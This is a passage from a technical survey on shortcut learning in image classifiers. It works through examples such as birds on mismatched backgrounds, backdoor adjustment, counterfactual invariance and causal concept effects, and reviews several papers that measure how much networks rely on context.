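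Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on samples from Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would have for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Making the birds larger or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on these pictures. These results are good evidence that unclear birds were not the whole explanation, because the Bayes-optimal classifier already uses the background as much as the statistics justify.

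It is less clear which part of training causes the bias. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which only compute weighted sums, and more in networks with nonlinear layers, especially deep ones. But Puli and colleagues prove that linear models can also depend more on the shortcut than on the object. The two results concern different kinds of data, since the better feature was right only 90% of the time in Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, whereas Puli and colleagues assume that it is always right. Under that assumption, gradient descent leads to the same classifications as the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary by a fixed margin. In their proof, this preference for small weights favours the shortcut. Nonlinear layers are therefore probably one source of the bias, but not the only one.

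A network that learns a shortcut first may later rely on it less. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network trained on coloured digits. The network learned the colour rapidly at the start, and the digit itself became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards the shortcut, although the noise gave no information about the class.

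The choice of training algorithm can also change the learned graph, even when the images are the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer algorithm that tends to learn several features at the same time. The researchers added a pixel to pictures of handwritten digits as a shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD recognised the digit better than Muon, because SGD favours the dominant feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better.

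Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring both reasons into one theory, which treats learning as a way of describing the labels in as few bits as possible. The cost of a rule p, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per image because the rule predicts less well than the best possible one. Suppose that an object rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a background rule but saves 0.1 bits per image. The background rule is then cheaper for up to 10,000 images, and the object rule is cheaper after that.

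One test of the theory used handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than five. Colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A watermark, one of a set of arbitrary patterns at the edge of the picture, was highly predictive but took many examples to learn. When the available cues were colour and shape, networks used colour with little data and the digit's shape with more. When the cues were shape and watermark, they used shape at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermark. The theory's predictions of when networks would switch cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switching points.

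More data from the same source can therefore remove a shortcut that the network uses only because it is easier to learn. But it can't be expected to remove one that is part of the best possible prediction, and may even give the network enough examples to learn it. However, Marty and colleagues assume that each rule uses entirely separate features, which is rarely true of photographs. Their own networks also moved gradually from one cue to another instead of switching all at once.

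### Associations that a model does not use

An association in the data doesn't guarantee an arrow in the learned graph. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for each separately, using text rather than image classifiers, which decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in this dataset, but that doesn't show that a classifier relies on the word.

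They first identified ten patterns that were statistically associated with a label in the data. A language model then edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and a second language model checked the edits. If removing the pattern clearly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, they counted the pattern as one the classifier used.

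They ran this test on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on the same data. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of its associated label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it, yet the test did not show that either model used it. A strong association is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a feature, but does not show that it does.

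Ravuru and Srivastava studied the classification of film reviews as positive or negative. They tested 13 word patterns that were associated with the label across two datasets, and found that the classifier used none of them. It could still have used emotional language. The edits to the reviews were meant to preserve their sentiment, so the result may only show that the other words were enough to predict the label.

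The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else in a sentence fixed, and that they often removed several patterns together. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributed, and some patterns counted as used may matter less than they appear to.

### Whether using context is an error

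If context makes predictions more accurate, it isn't obvious that a classifier should ignore it. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, asks whether a car sinking in the ocean should get a low "car" score because of its unusual surroundings, and answers that it depends on the application. A classifier meant to perform best on average on pictures like the training pictures should use the ocean as evidence, but one meant to help rescue the driver should recognise the car anyway.

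In the bird example, whether it helps to follow the background depends on where people use the classifier. Suppose all the birds are so far away that each one gives evidence of only 4 to 1 for one class or the other. A classifier that uses only the bird is then right 80% of the time on any background. Background evidence of 19 to 1 always outweighs the bird, so the Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution follows the background in every picture and is right 95% of the time. In a new place, this classifier is right only when the background matches the bird, so it does better than the bird-only classifier if they match in more than 80% of pictures and worse if they match in fewer.

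Someone who expects the match rate to stay near 95% has a good argument for using context. The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the classifier will be used, or if mistakes on unusual pictures are especially harmful. Developers who know the new match rate could also adjust how much the classifier relies on the background instead of making it ignore the background, but a classifier with fixed weights won't make that adjustment by itself.

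This defence applies only to context that improves predictions, so it doesn't apply to B. On ordinary test pictures, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, B scores .961 and A scores .98. B gives the background more weight than even the training distribution justifies. Hermann and colleagues measured this kind of excess on Waterbirds.

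## Observing the context and fixing it

Anyone with a trained classifier and test images can count how often the classifier labels a picture "waterbird" when the background is water and when it is land. The counts are similar for classifiers A, B and K, although A uses only the bird, K uses only the background and B uses both.

Of the ordinary test images with a water background, 95% show a waterbird and 5% a landbird. A therefore labels an image with water "waterbird" with probability

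0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = .932,

and an image with land with probability

0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = .068.

The difference of .864 comes entirely from the birds, since most of the birds on water are waterbirds.

Now suppose we put the same birds, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds, all on water and then all on land. Classifier A labels (0.98 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.50 of the pictures "waterbird" on either background, so the difference is zero. The same calculations for B and K give the rest of the table.

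| Classifier | Observed, water | Observed, land | Observed difference | do(water) | do(land) | Difference under do(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .932 | .068 | .864 | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| B | .951 | .049 | .902 | .69 | .31 | .38 |
| K | .98 | .02 | .96 | .98 | .02 | .96 |

The observed difference is nearly the same for A and B. A classifier that identified every bird correctly and ignored the background would have an observed difference of .90, practically the same as B's. The difference under do(C) is clearly different for each of the three classifiers.

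### Adjusting for the object

It is sometimes possible to calculate the second kind of difference without making any new images. The first step is to split the probability by object:

P(Ŷ | do(C = c)) = Σ_o P(Ŷ | do(C = c), o) · P(o | do(C = c)),

where Σ_o means adding up over all the objects. Putting a bird on a new background doesn't change which bird it is, so P(o | do(C = c)) is just P(o). And if nothing else links context and prediction among pictures of the same object, it makes no difference whether someone set the context to c or it happened to be c. We can then replace P(Ŷ | do(C = c), o) with P(Ŷ | c, o), which gives

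P(Ŷ | do(C = c)) = Σ_o P(Ŷ | c, o) · P(o).

Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path starts with an arrow pointing into C, such as C ← location → O → X → Ŷ. Comparing pictures of the same object blocks this path. The observed probability P(Ŷ | c) is the same sum with P(o | c) in place of P(o). For pictures with water, waterbirds have a weight of .95 in the observed sum and .5 in the adjusted one. The difference in weights accounts for the whole gap between the two halves of the table.

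The formula is correct only if the graph is, and the graph assumes that the context doesn't cause the object. If a car is there because of a bridge, setting the context to "no bridge" would also change how many cars there are, and P(o) would be the wrong weight.

The adjustment also assumes that, for a given object, nothing else affects both the context and the prediction. Suppose another classifier, D, uses only the bird. It is right about 98% of nearby birds and 60% of distant ones. If all the matching pictures show nearby birds and all the mismatched ones show distant birds, D's results for the four combinations are .98, .60, .40 and .02, the same as B's. The adjustment would then give an effect of .38 for D, even though D never uses the background.

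A similar error can arise because the formula uses the object, but datasets record only a label. The label "waterbird" covers both ducks and gulls. If the waterbirds on land are mostly gulls, and the classifier recognises gulls less reliably than ducks, comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water doesn't hold the object fixed.

The adjustment can also correct for selection if the selection depended only on object and context. For example, comparing cows on grass with cows on sand is still fair in the collection that favoured typical pictures of cows and camels. It would be unfair if the collector had kept atypical pictures only when they were unusually sharp.

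### Rare combinations

Overlap is the condition that every combination of object and context occurs in the data. Without it, P(Ŷ | c, o) has no value for the missing combinations, and the sum can't be calculated.

In the bird example, 1,000 test images include about 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. For B's rate of .60 on waterbirds on land, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate, is

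√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 25) ≈ .10.

A sample rate of .60 is therefore compatible with true rates from about .40 to .80. B's adjusted difference of .38 has a standard error of about .07, which is small enough to tell B from A but too large to rank B against a similar classifier. With 250 images in each of the four combinations, the standard error would be about .023. Reaching that precision with the original proportions would take about nine times as many images.

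If the association is perfect, there are no mismatched images. A, B and K all predict "waterbird" for 98% of the pictures with water and 2% of those with land. All three therefore have an observed difference of .96, and a larger test set of the same kind can't distinguish them.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) deliberately creates this situation with unedited animal photographs. In the training set, each animal in a pair of similar animals, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, always appears against its own kind of background. The test set also includes pictures of each animal against the other's kind of background, because only these can show whether the classifier relies on the background.

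Makar and colleagues use the same idea as backdoor adjustment, but they apply it as weights on images during training. An image with label y and context c gets the weight

P(y) · P(c) ÷ P(y, c).

In the bird example, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.475 = .526 for a matched image and 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.025 = 10 for a mismatched one. After the test images are weighted, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the total, so label and context are no longer associated. B's observed difference then becomes .38.

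During training, Makar and colleagues multiply each image's loss by its weight, so that the network learns as if the images came from a collection without the association. They explicitly assume overlap, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Even with overlap, one mismatched image counts as much as 19 matched ones, so a few odd pictures can have a large influence. By a common rule of thumb for weighted averages, 1,000 images with these weights are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones. Their regulariser, an extra penalty in the loss, reduces the variability caused by the uneven weights by pushing the network's internal representations to have the same distribution on both backgrounds.

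### Counterfactual invariance

The calculations so far compare rates. Veitch and colleagues define a stricter property that applies to each image. Write X(c) for the image that would have resulted if someone had set the context to c and left everything else unchanged. A classifier h is counterfactually invariant to the context if

h(X(c)) = h(X(c′))

for all contexts c and c′, apart from cases whose total probability is zero. Except for those cases, this is the same as having no arrow from C to Ŷ in the learned graph.

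Ordinary data can't confirm this property, because each photograph shows its bird on only one background. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which patterns an invariant classifier must produce in ordinary data. These patterns depend on the causal graph of the data (Theorem 3.2).

| How the data came about | What must hold if the classifier is invariant |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label generates the image | Ŷ ⊥ C given Y |
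| Causal: the image generates the label, with no selection but possibly a common cause of C and Y | Ŷ ⊥ C |
| Causal, with possible selection but no common cause, and a purely spurious association | Ŷ ⊥ C given Y |

An invariant classifier can depend only on X_∖C, the part of the image that the context C doesn't influence. In the anti-causal graph, the open path from C to X_∖C runs through the label Y, so conditioning on Y blocks it.

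In the causal graph with a common cause, the path X_∖C → Y ← common cause → C is closed until someone learns the label, because the label is a common effect. An invariant classifier's predictions should therefore be independent of the context when we compare all images. If we compared only images with the same label, we would open the path and could find a dependence even though the classifier was invariant.

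With selection, the path is X_∖C → Y → kept ← C. The dataset contains only images that were kept, which opens the path, and knowing the label closes it. Knowing the label could also open another path, through features that the context influences and that affect the label. The theorem requires the association to be purely spurious to exclude this second path.

The right test can depend on where the labels came from, even when the images are the same. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on coloured patches stuck to the skin. If the labels are biopsy results, the analyst should compare pictures with and without patches within each diagnosis. If the labels are doctors' visual judgements, and the clinics that use patches also judge more strictly, the analyst should compare all pictures with patches to all pictures without them, regardless of diagnosis.

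Photographs from the web often fit neither causal case. A photograph's location affects both the animal and the ground. This links the context directly to X_∖C, and the causal graph in the theorem has no such link. Even a classifier that used only the animal would then fail the test in the second row.

Suppose the bird example has the same anti-causal graph as Waterbirds. The correct test is then whether a classifier's predictions are independent of the context given the label. Classifier A passes, because it labels 98% of waterbirds and 2% of landbirds "waterbird" on either background. It would fail a test of overall independence, because it labels 93.2% of birds on water "waterbird" but only 6.8% of birds on land. Classifier B fails the test within labels, because the share of waterbirds it labels "waterbird" falls from 98% on water to 60% on land.

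Requiring overall independence here would sharply limit accuracy. A classifier that labels the same share of pictures "waterbird" on water as on land can be right about at most 55% of the ordinary test images, because the true share of waterbirds differs so much between the two backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues warn that a mismatched requirement may throw away more information than necessary. Makar and colleagues can require overall independence because they first weight the data. In the weighted data, A's rate is .50 on both backgrounds.

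Research on fairness uses the same two conditions, with a protected attribute such as sex or race in place of the background. Researchers call it "demographic parity" when the prediction is independent of the attribute overall, and "equalized odds" when it is independent given the true label. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual invariance implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

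If the assumed graph is right, a classifier that fails the appropriate test is not invariant, but one that passes may not be invariant either. The test compares distributions, so a classifier could misjudge different birds on water and on land and still pass if its rates stayed equal. The data may also lack the context that matters. For example, a classifier that behaves identically on grass and water could still change its answer on snow.

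An omitted common cause can also hide an effect. For example, waterbirds on land might be easier to photograph from nearby, and the clearer view could offset the harm done by the unusual background. Veitch and colleagues conclude that this gap between the test and the property is a fundamental limit of observational data. Separately, a sample of 25 mismatched images can easily be too small to reveal a modest dependence.

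Invariance also has a practical benefit, under conditions given in a second theorem by Veitch and colleagues. When these hold in the anti-causal graph, the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant classifier for any new setting in which only the non-causal association between label and context has changed.

### Testing features without changing images

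Researchers had already used comparisons within a class to test which features a network relies on. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020) start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. The prediction can't cause a feature of the image, because the network computes the prediction afterwards. In their graph, only the true class can cause both the feature and the prediction. They therefore conclude that the network uses a feature if the feature and the prediction are still dependent once the class is known.

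Reimers and colleagues first tried this on tiny pictures of a box or a cross with random noise added to each pixel. They trained a small network on 10,000 of them. Seven patterns of 3 × 2 pixels appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to distinguish the two classes. The network had only one filter of that size, so it could learn only one pattern, and the researchers could tell which one from its weights.

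All seven patterns were almost perfectly correlated with the output, each accounting for at least 97.8% of its variation. Within classes, only the pattern that matched the filter still showed a significant dependence at the .05 level. The p-values for the other six were between .384 and .980. A's observed difference of .864 has the same problem and the same remedy.

The method needs only the feature, the prediction and the true class, so it works without access to the network's weights. It also helps where an intervention would be hard to define. Reimers and colleagues tested whether a skin-lesion classifier used the symmetry of a lesion's shape. Making a symmetric lesion asymmetric would also change its area, colour and border, and there are infinitely many ways to do it, each with different side effects. Their test indicated that the classifier used symmetry to identify seborrheic keratosis,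 a harmless growth, but not to identify melanoma.

The weak point is the claim that only the class can cause both the feature and the prediction. The toy pictures had little besides the class to link one pattern with another, but in photographs of waterbirds, the background may be correlated with the species, the distance and the light. A classifier that used only the species would then appear to use the background too. Reichenbach's principle, as Reimers and colleagues use it, also leaves out associations that come from selection.

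Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, allow for unrecorded causes. They apply an algorithm called FCI to the network's predictions and a list of features that people can name, such as a bird's wing shape. FCI searches for causal graphs that fit the data. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever the two variables are independent given some of the others. It then uses the pattern of independences to determine, where possible, which way the remaining links point.

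An arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature is a cause. A two-headed arrow means an unrecorded variable causes both the feature and the prediction, and the feature doesn't affect the prediction. A third kind of link leaves open whether the feature is a cause, shares an unrecorded cause with the prediction, or both. Sani and colleagues supply only one piece of causal knowledge, that the prediction can't cause the features. They also assume that there are no causal loops and that every independence in the data reflects a missing link, which rules out effects that cancel exactly.

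One simulation used 5,000 generated pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. The target depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely. A ResNet-18 trained on the pictures reached 81% accuracy on new ones. Circles were then left off the list of features, as an analyst might do by mistake. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause. It also put a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction, which showed that something relevant was missing from the list.

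Sani and colleagues used 3,538 photographs of real birds in nine broad groups and a network that classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. Each photograph came with 312 yes-or-no descriptions. They merged these into 26 attributes, partly because some combinations of so many descriptions would rarely or never occur, which is the overlap problem again. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, wing shape and wing pattern appeared most consistently as possible causes of the prediction.

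The descriptions concerned the bird, so this result gives no information about the background. If the background affected predictions, FCI could at best have indicated that some cause was missing. Sani and colleagues note that annotations of features such as lighting might also be informative.

Sani and colleagues applied the same procedure to 239 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. It picked out three findings, including fluid around the lungs, which they describe as clinically relevant. This is reassuring, but it doesn't confirm that the method found the actual causes of the network's predictions, because a plausible feature can be associated with a prediction without being used to make it. They acknowledge that the true graph is unknown and suggest checking such results by making realistic changes to the images and observing the predictions.

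### Animals on usual and unusual backgrounds

A simpler method is to sort natural photographs by background and compare accuracy. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a dataset called CounterAnimal. It tests CLIP models, which are networks trained on images and captions, mostly from the web. A CLIP model classifies a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, and picking the closest.

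Wang and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, grass and sky. They then tested one CLIP model on each animal against each background, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The final dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

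The chosen model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy fell from 67.13% to 36.95%, a drop of about 30 points. The other 20 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues list had drops of 9.39 to 24.20 points. Larger models generally had smaller drops, but more training data alone didn't reliably reduce the drop.

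The chosen model's drop is inflated because its own mistakes determined the groups. The other models' drops are better evidence that the hard photographs are hard in general, but they don't show why. Comparing polar bears only with other polar bears removes the association between class and background, as in backdoor adjustment, but not differences in distance, pose or visibility between bears on snow and bears on grass. Such differences can look exactly like reliance on the background, as they did with classifier D.

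Networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the hard groups, by 7.65 to 20.31 points. Their drops were generally smaller than those of the CLIP models, which Wang and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to these backgrounds. Among models with the ViT-B/16 design, the one trained on ImageNet dropped by 9.99 points and the CLIP models by 14.42 to 20.94. But Wang and colleagues had selected the groups using a CLIP model's errors, so the comparison probably put CLIP at a disadvantage.

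A year later, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two explanations. The researchers used a segmentation model, which divides a picture into its parts, to find the animal, then replaced everything else with grey and cropped the picture around the animal. If the background caused the whole drop, the gap between the groups should disappear. For one CLIP model, it fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background is a factor, but that the unusual photographs may be about eight to ten points harder for other reasons.

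These numbers divide the drop only roughly. Cropping makes a small animal larger, so some of the improvement may come from size. But imperfect outlines can leave some background or cut off part of the animal. When the researchers used a different method to find the outlines, 12.7 points of the gap remained. They also chose among candidate outlines by picking the one that gave the correct class the highest score. A real user couldn't do this, but choosing without the correct answer left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

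AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as extra input, reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence about the photographs themselves, because the network still receives the background and could use it.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects more generally that a model can score lower on the hard group without relying on the background, and can score high without relying on the animal. It introduces a dataset of controlled variants instead. *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the original drop in accuracy as showing that CLIP relies partly on the background. That claim is defensible given the results with grey backgrounds, but the drop alone doesn't establish it and can't show how much CLIP relies on the background.

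### "Causal intervention" as a training method

Some papers use the phrase "causal intervention" for something different, an adjustment that they build into the training of a network. Shao and colleagues' method for locating ducks on water is an example. Such methods typically treat the context as a common cause of image and label, and try to learn

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) · P(c).

This is also a backdoor adjustment, but for the effect of the image on the label, whereas the test of a finished classifier concerns P(Ŷ | do(C = c)), the effect of the context on the prediction. Training doesn't necessarily involve putting a bird on a different background. It produces a new network with its own learned graph, and someone still has to change the context to find out whether that graph has an arrow from C to Ŷ.

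Dividing the training images by context is not enough to apply the formula, because adding up the groups' ordinary losses gives the ordinary loss for the whole collection and leaves training unchanged. Some methods therefore add a penalty when the best final classification layer differs between groups. This encourages the network to find features that predict the label in the same way in every context.

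The groups can be wrong. When nobody has recorded the context, some methods automatically separate object features from context features using attention, a mechanism that gives different weights to different parts of an image. What these methods treat as context may include a mediator, a variable on the path by which the image properly affects the label. For example, webbed feet are evidence that a bird is a waterbird, but a network could group them with the context because they mostly appear in pictures with water.

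Let s stand for the true context features and m for the mediator. If the two are properly separated, the adjustment is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_s Σ_m P(Y | X, m, s) · P(m | X) · P(s).

The image still determines how likely each value of m is, so the feet still count as evidence. If the method mixes m with s, it averages over the feet as though they were background and removes part of the effect it was meant to keep. The trained network could then rely less on water but also be worse at telling a duck from a crow.

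## Which effect of the context is being measured

Suppose a warden floods a meadow. The landbirds leave, waterbirds arrive, and the background of every new photograph changes from grass to water. Classifier A, which uses only the bird, predicts "waterbird" far more often. Flooding the meadow therefore has a large effect on A's predictions, although A does not use the background as a shortcut.

### Total and direct effects

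In the meadow, the context is a cause of the object, so the habitat can influence the prediction by two routes:

habitat → bird → image → Ŷ

habitat → background → image → Ŷ

The total effect of the context, here the bird's habitat, is the change it causes in the prediction both directly and through the bird. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when someone changes the habitat but keeps the bird the same.

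If the flood raises the share of waterbirds from 5% to 95%, the total effect on A is .864 and the direct effect is 0. The total effect equals A's observed difference because nothing else links habitat and prediction in this graph.

For classifier B, which uses both bird and background, the total effect is .902. The direct effect is .38 for either kind of bird. The remaining .522 comes from changing the birds while keeping the land background, which raises B's rate from .049 to .571.

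Only the direct effect is a test for a shortcut. The total effect is useful for other questions, such as how many more "waterbird" alerts the warden should expect from the cameras after the flood.

### Average and individual effects

A direct effect can also disappear when we average it over many pictures. Classifier E, another invented example, behaves like B on waterbirds but not on landbirds. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier labels "waterbird".

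| Picture | B | E |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | .98 | .98 |
| Waterbird on land | .60 | .60 |
| Landbird on water | .40 | .02 |
| Landbird on land | .02 | .40 |

With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, E labels half of the pictures "waterbird" on either background, so the average effect of changing land to water is 0. But the effect is +.38 for waterbirds and −.38 for landbirds. E classifies 98% of the birds correctly on water and only 60% on land.

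B has an average effect of .38, but with equal numbers of each bird it is right 79% of the time on both water and land. An analyst who compared only accuracy on the two backgrounds would miss B's reliance on the background, and one who calculated only the average effect would miss E's.

The average also depends on which birds are in the test set. E's average effect is +.342 if 95% of them are waterbirds and −.342 if 5% are.

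Calculating the effect separately for each class solves the problem for E. But effects can also cancel within a class, for example if water helps the classifier with ducks and hinders it with gulls. Counterfactual invariance, as Veitch and colleagues define it, rules out such cancelling.

The rates in the table give only a range for the share of individual answers that change. E labels 98% of waterbirds correctly on water and 60% on land, so between 38% and 42% of them must get a different answer when the background changes. If both rates were 50%, the share could be anything from none to all. To measure the exact share, the analyst needs matched pairs, which are pairs of images that differ only in context.

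### Context that steers and context that obscures

The background also affects B and E differently. Land makes B more likely to predict "landbird" for any bird, but it makes both kinds of bird harder for E to recognise. E's difficulty could arise without any learned association between land and landbirds, for instance if dry grass hides the outlines of all birds.

With two classes, we can separate these parts. Let Δ_w and Δ_l be the changes in the share labelled "waterbird" when the background goes from land to water, for waterbirds and landbirds respectively. Then

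steering = (Δ_w + Δ_l) ÷ 2

change in accuracy = (Δ_w − Δ_l) ÷ 2.

B has .38 and 0, and E has 0 and .38. A real classifier may have some of both.

A test with watermarks shows why the distinction matters. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image and tested a range of networks.

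Adding the watermark reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, from 76.1% to 49.4% over all 1,000 classes. The probability it gave to "carton", averaged over all the images, rose by 7.56 percentage points from almost nothing. The shift towards "carton" therefore probably explains only part of the 26.7-point drop in accuracy. The watermark also covers part of the object and may push some predictions towards other classes. Li and colleagues treat the whole drop as a measure of reliance on the watermark, which seems too strong.

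Accuracy on cartons gives clearer evidence. It rose by 40 points, but it should have fallen too if the watermark only made pictures harder to recognise. For one CLIP model, adding the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the average "carton" probability by 0.01 points. Its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points, though this is a difference of only six pictures because the validation set has 50 cartons.

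### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the average effect of an intervention a name and tested whether other methods recover it. A concept in their sense is anything in a picture that people can name, such as a car, a bicycle or night-time. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

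E[Ŷ | do(C = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(C = 0)],

where E means the average over images. Statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect.

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept and leave all the others as they were. The effect is direct because the object is among the concepts that stay the same. Goyal and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail when concepts exclude each other. For instance, nobody can turn a scene to night and keep the midday sun in it.

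For a concept with more than two values, such as colour, they define an effect for each pair of values a and b:

E[Ŷ | do(C = a)] − E[Ŷ | do(C = b)].

They can also take b as a base value, usually the one the image already has, and average over all the other values.

To know the true effect, Goyal and colleagues built pictures in which they could change the concept exactly. In one dataset, each picture contains a single bar. The class is the bar's direction, and the concept is its colour, red or green. In another, they pasted an object such as a dog onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. The class is the room, so the pasted object is the context.

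Goyal and colleagues compared the true effect with the observed difference, which is given by the same formula without the do-operator. They also calculated a score with TCAV, a method that uses a network's internal representations to rate how important a concept is for a class. They describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations.

| Share of training images with the concept | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
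|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | .00 | .21 | .76 |
| Red: 99% of horizontal bars, 1% of vertical | .58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | .13 | .23 | .72 |
| Object: 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | .69 | .84 | 1.00 |
| Object: 99% of bathrooms, 50% of showers | .33 | .49 | .94 |

In the first row, the classifier ignores colour. If the test bars have the same mix of colours, 60% of the red ones and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier has an observed difference of .20. Almost all of the measured difference of .21 is therefore due to the data.

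We shouldn't compare the size of TCAV scores directly with the true effects, because the scores are not differences in probability. But a score of .76 for a colour that the network ignores is still misleading. In another run, 90% of horizontal and 10% of vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network again learned to ignore colour, yet the TCAV score was 1.0.

Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the two rooms were easier to tell apart, classifiers tended not to use the pasted object and its true effect was zero, even though the object was still associated with the class. This fits the argument that context helps a classifier more when the main evidence is unclear.

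When nobody can rebuild the pictures exactly, Goyal and colleagues train an image generator to produce pairs that differ in the concept. For the bars with the strongest association, the true effect was .58. One version of this method estimated .59, and another, which starts from real test images, estimated .30. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking a generator with a dummy concept that should have no effect. Their estimate for such a concept was .003 on pictures of coloured digits, but a generator can pass this check and still give wrong estimates for other concepts.

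### Scores, probabilities and classes

An analyst also has to choose how to measure a change in the prediction. Most networks calculate a score for each class, then convert the scores into probabilities. With two classes, we can use the log-odds as the score, where 0 means a probability of 50%.

Suppose a water background adds 2 to the "waterbird" score of every bird. For an unclear bird, this might raise the score from −1 to 1 and the probability from .27 to .73, which changes the predicted class. For a clear bird, the score might rise from 4 to 6 and the probability from .982 to .998. The classifier uses the background in the same way for both birds, but the probability changes about 30 times as much for the unclear one.

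Which of these outcomes to measure depends on the purpose. The score is the most sensitive to small influences. The predicted class matters most if people act only on the final answer, but an analyst who reports only changes in class may miss a background that would change the answer when the bird is slightly less clear.

With many classes, averaging can make a large effect look small. For coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute change in probability over the ten digits. The largest possible mean is .2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two of the ten values, each by 1. In their most strongly biased dataset, the true effect of colour was .094, nearly half of that maximum, and the observed difference was .154.

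Measuring an effect of the context also means comparing two contexts, and the result can depend on which replacement is chosen. Suppose a classifier gives a duck a "waterbird" probability of .98 on water, .95 on plain grey and .60 on land. Replacing water with grey lowers the probability by .03, while replacing it with land lowers it by .38. A test using only grey would suggest that the background hardly matters. The training images may also have included no birds on plain grey, so the classifier's output there could reflect how unusual the image is.

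If the test averages over many replacement contexts, the analyst must decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for correcting CLIP's predictions that combines CLIP's internal representation of the object with representations of other scenes and averages the results. The scenes came from a separate photograph collection, from other images in the same batch, or from written descriptions.

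On Waterbirds, plain CLIP with the ViT-B/32 design correctly classified 34.55% of the pictures in its worst combination of bird and background. The corrected versions reached 79.16% when the replacement scenes came from separate photographs, 71.81% when they came from images in the batch and 65.73% when they came from descriptions. Average accuracy followed the opposite order, rising from 79.96% with separate photographs to 83.69% with descriptions. These figures measure a correction to CLIP, not CLIP itself, but they show how much results can depend on the replacement scenes.

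### The total direct effect

In research on images, "total direct effect" often means an effect of the object, although it sounds like another name for the direct effect of context.

*Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) used it for networks that describe how two things in a picture are related, such as a dog standing on a surfboard. People who label such pictures often choose vague words, so a trained network tends to answer "on" instead of "standing on". Tang and colleagues wanted an answer based on the visual details of the dog and the board.

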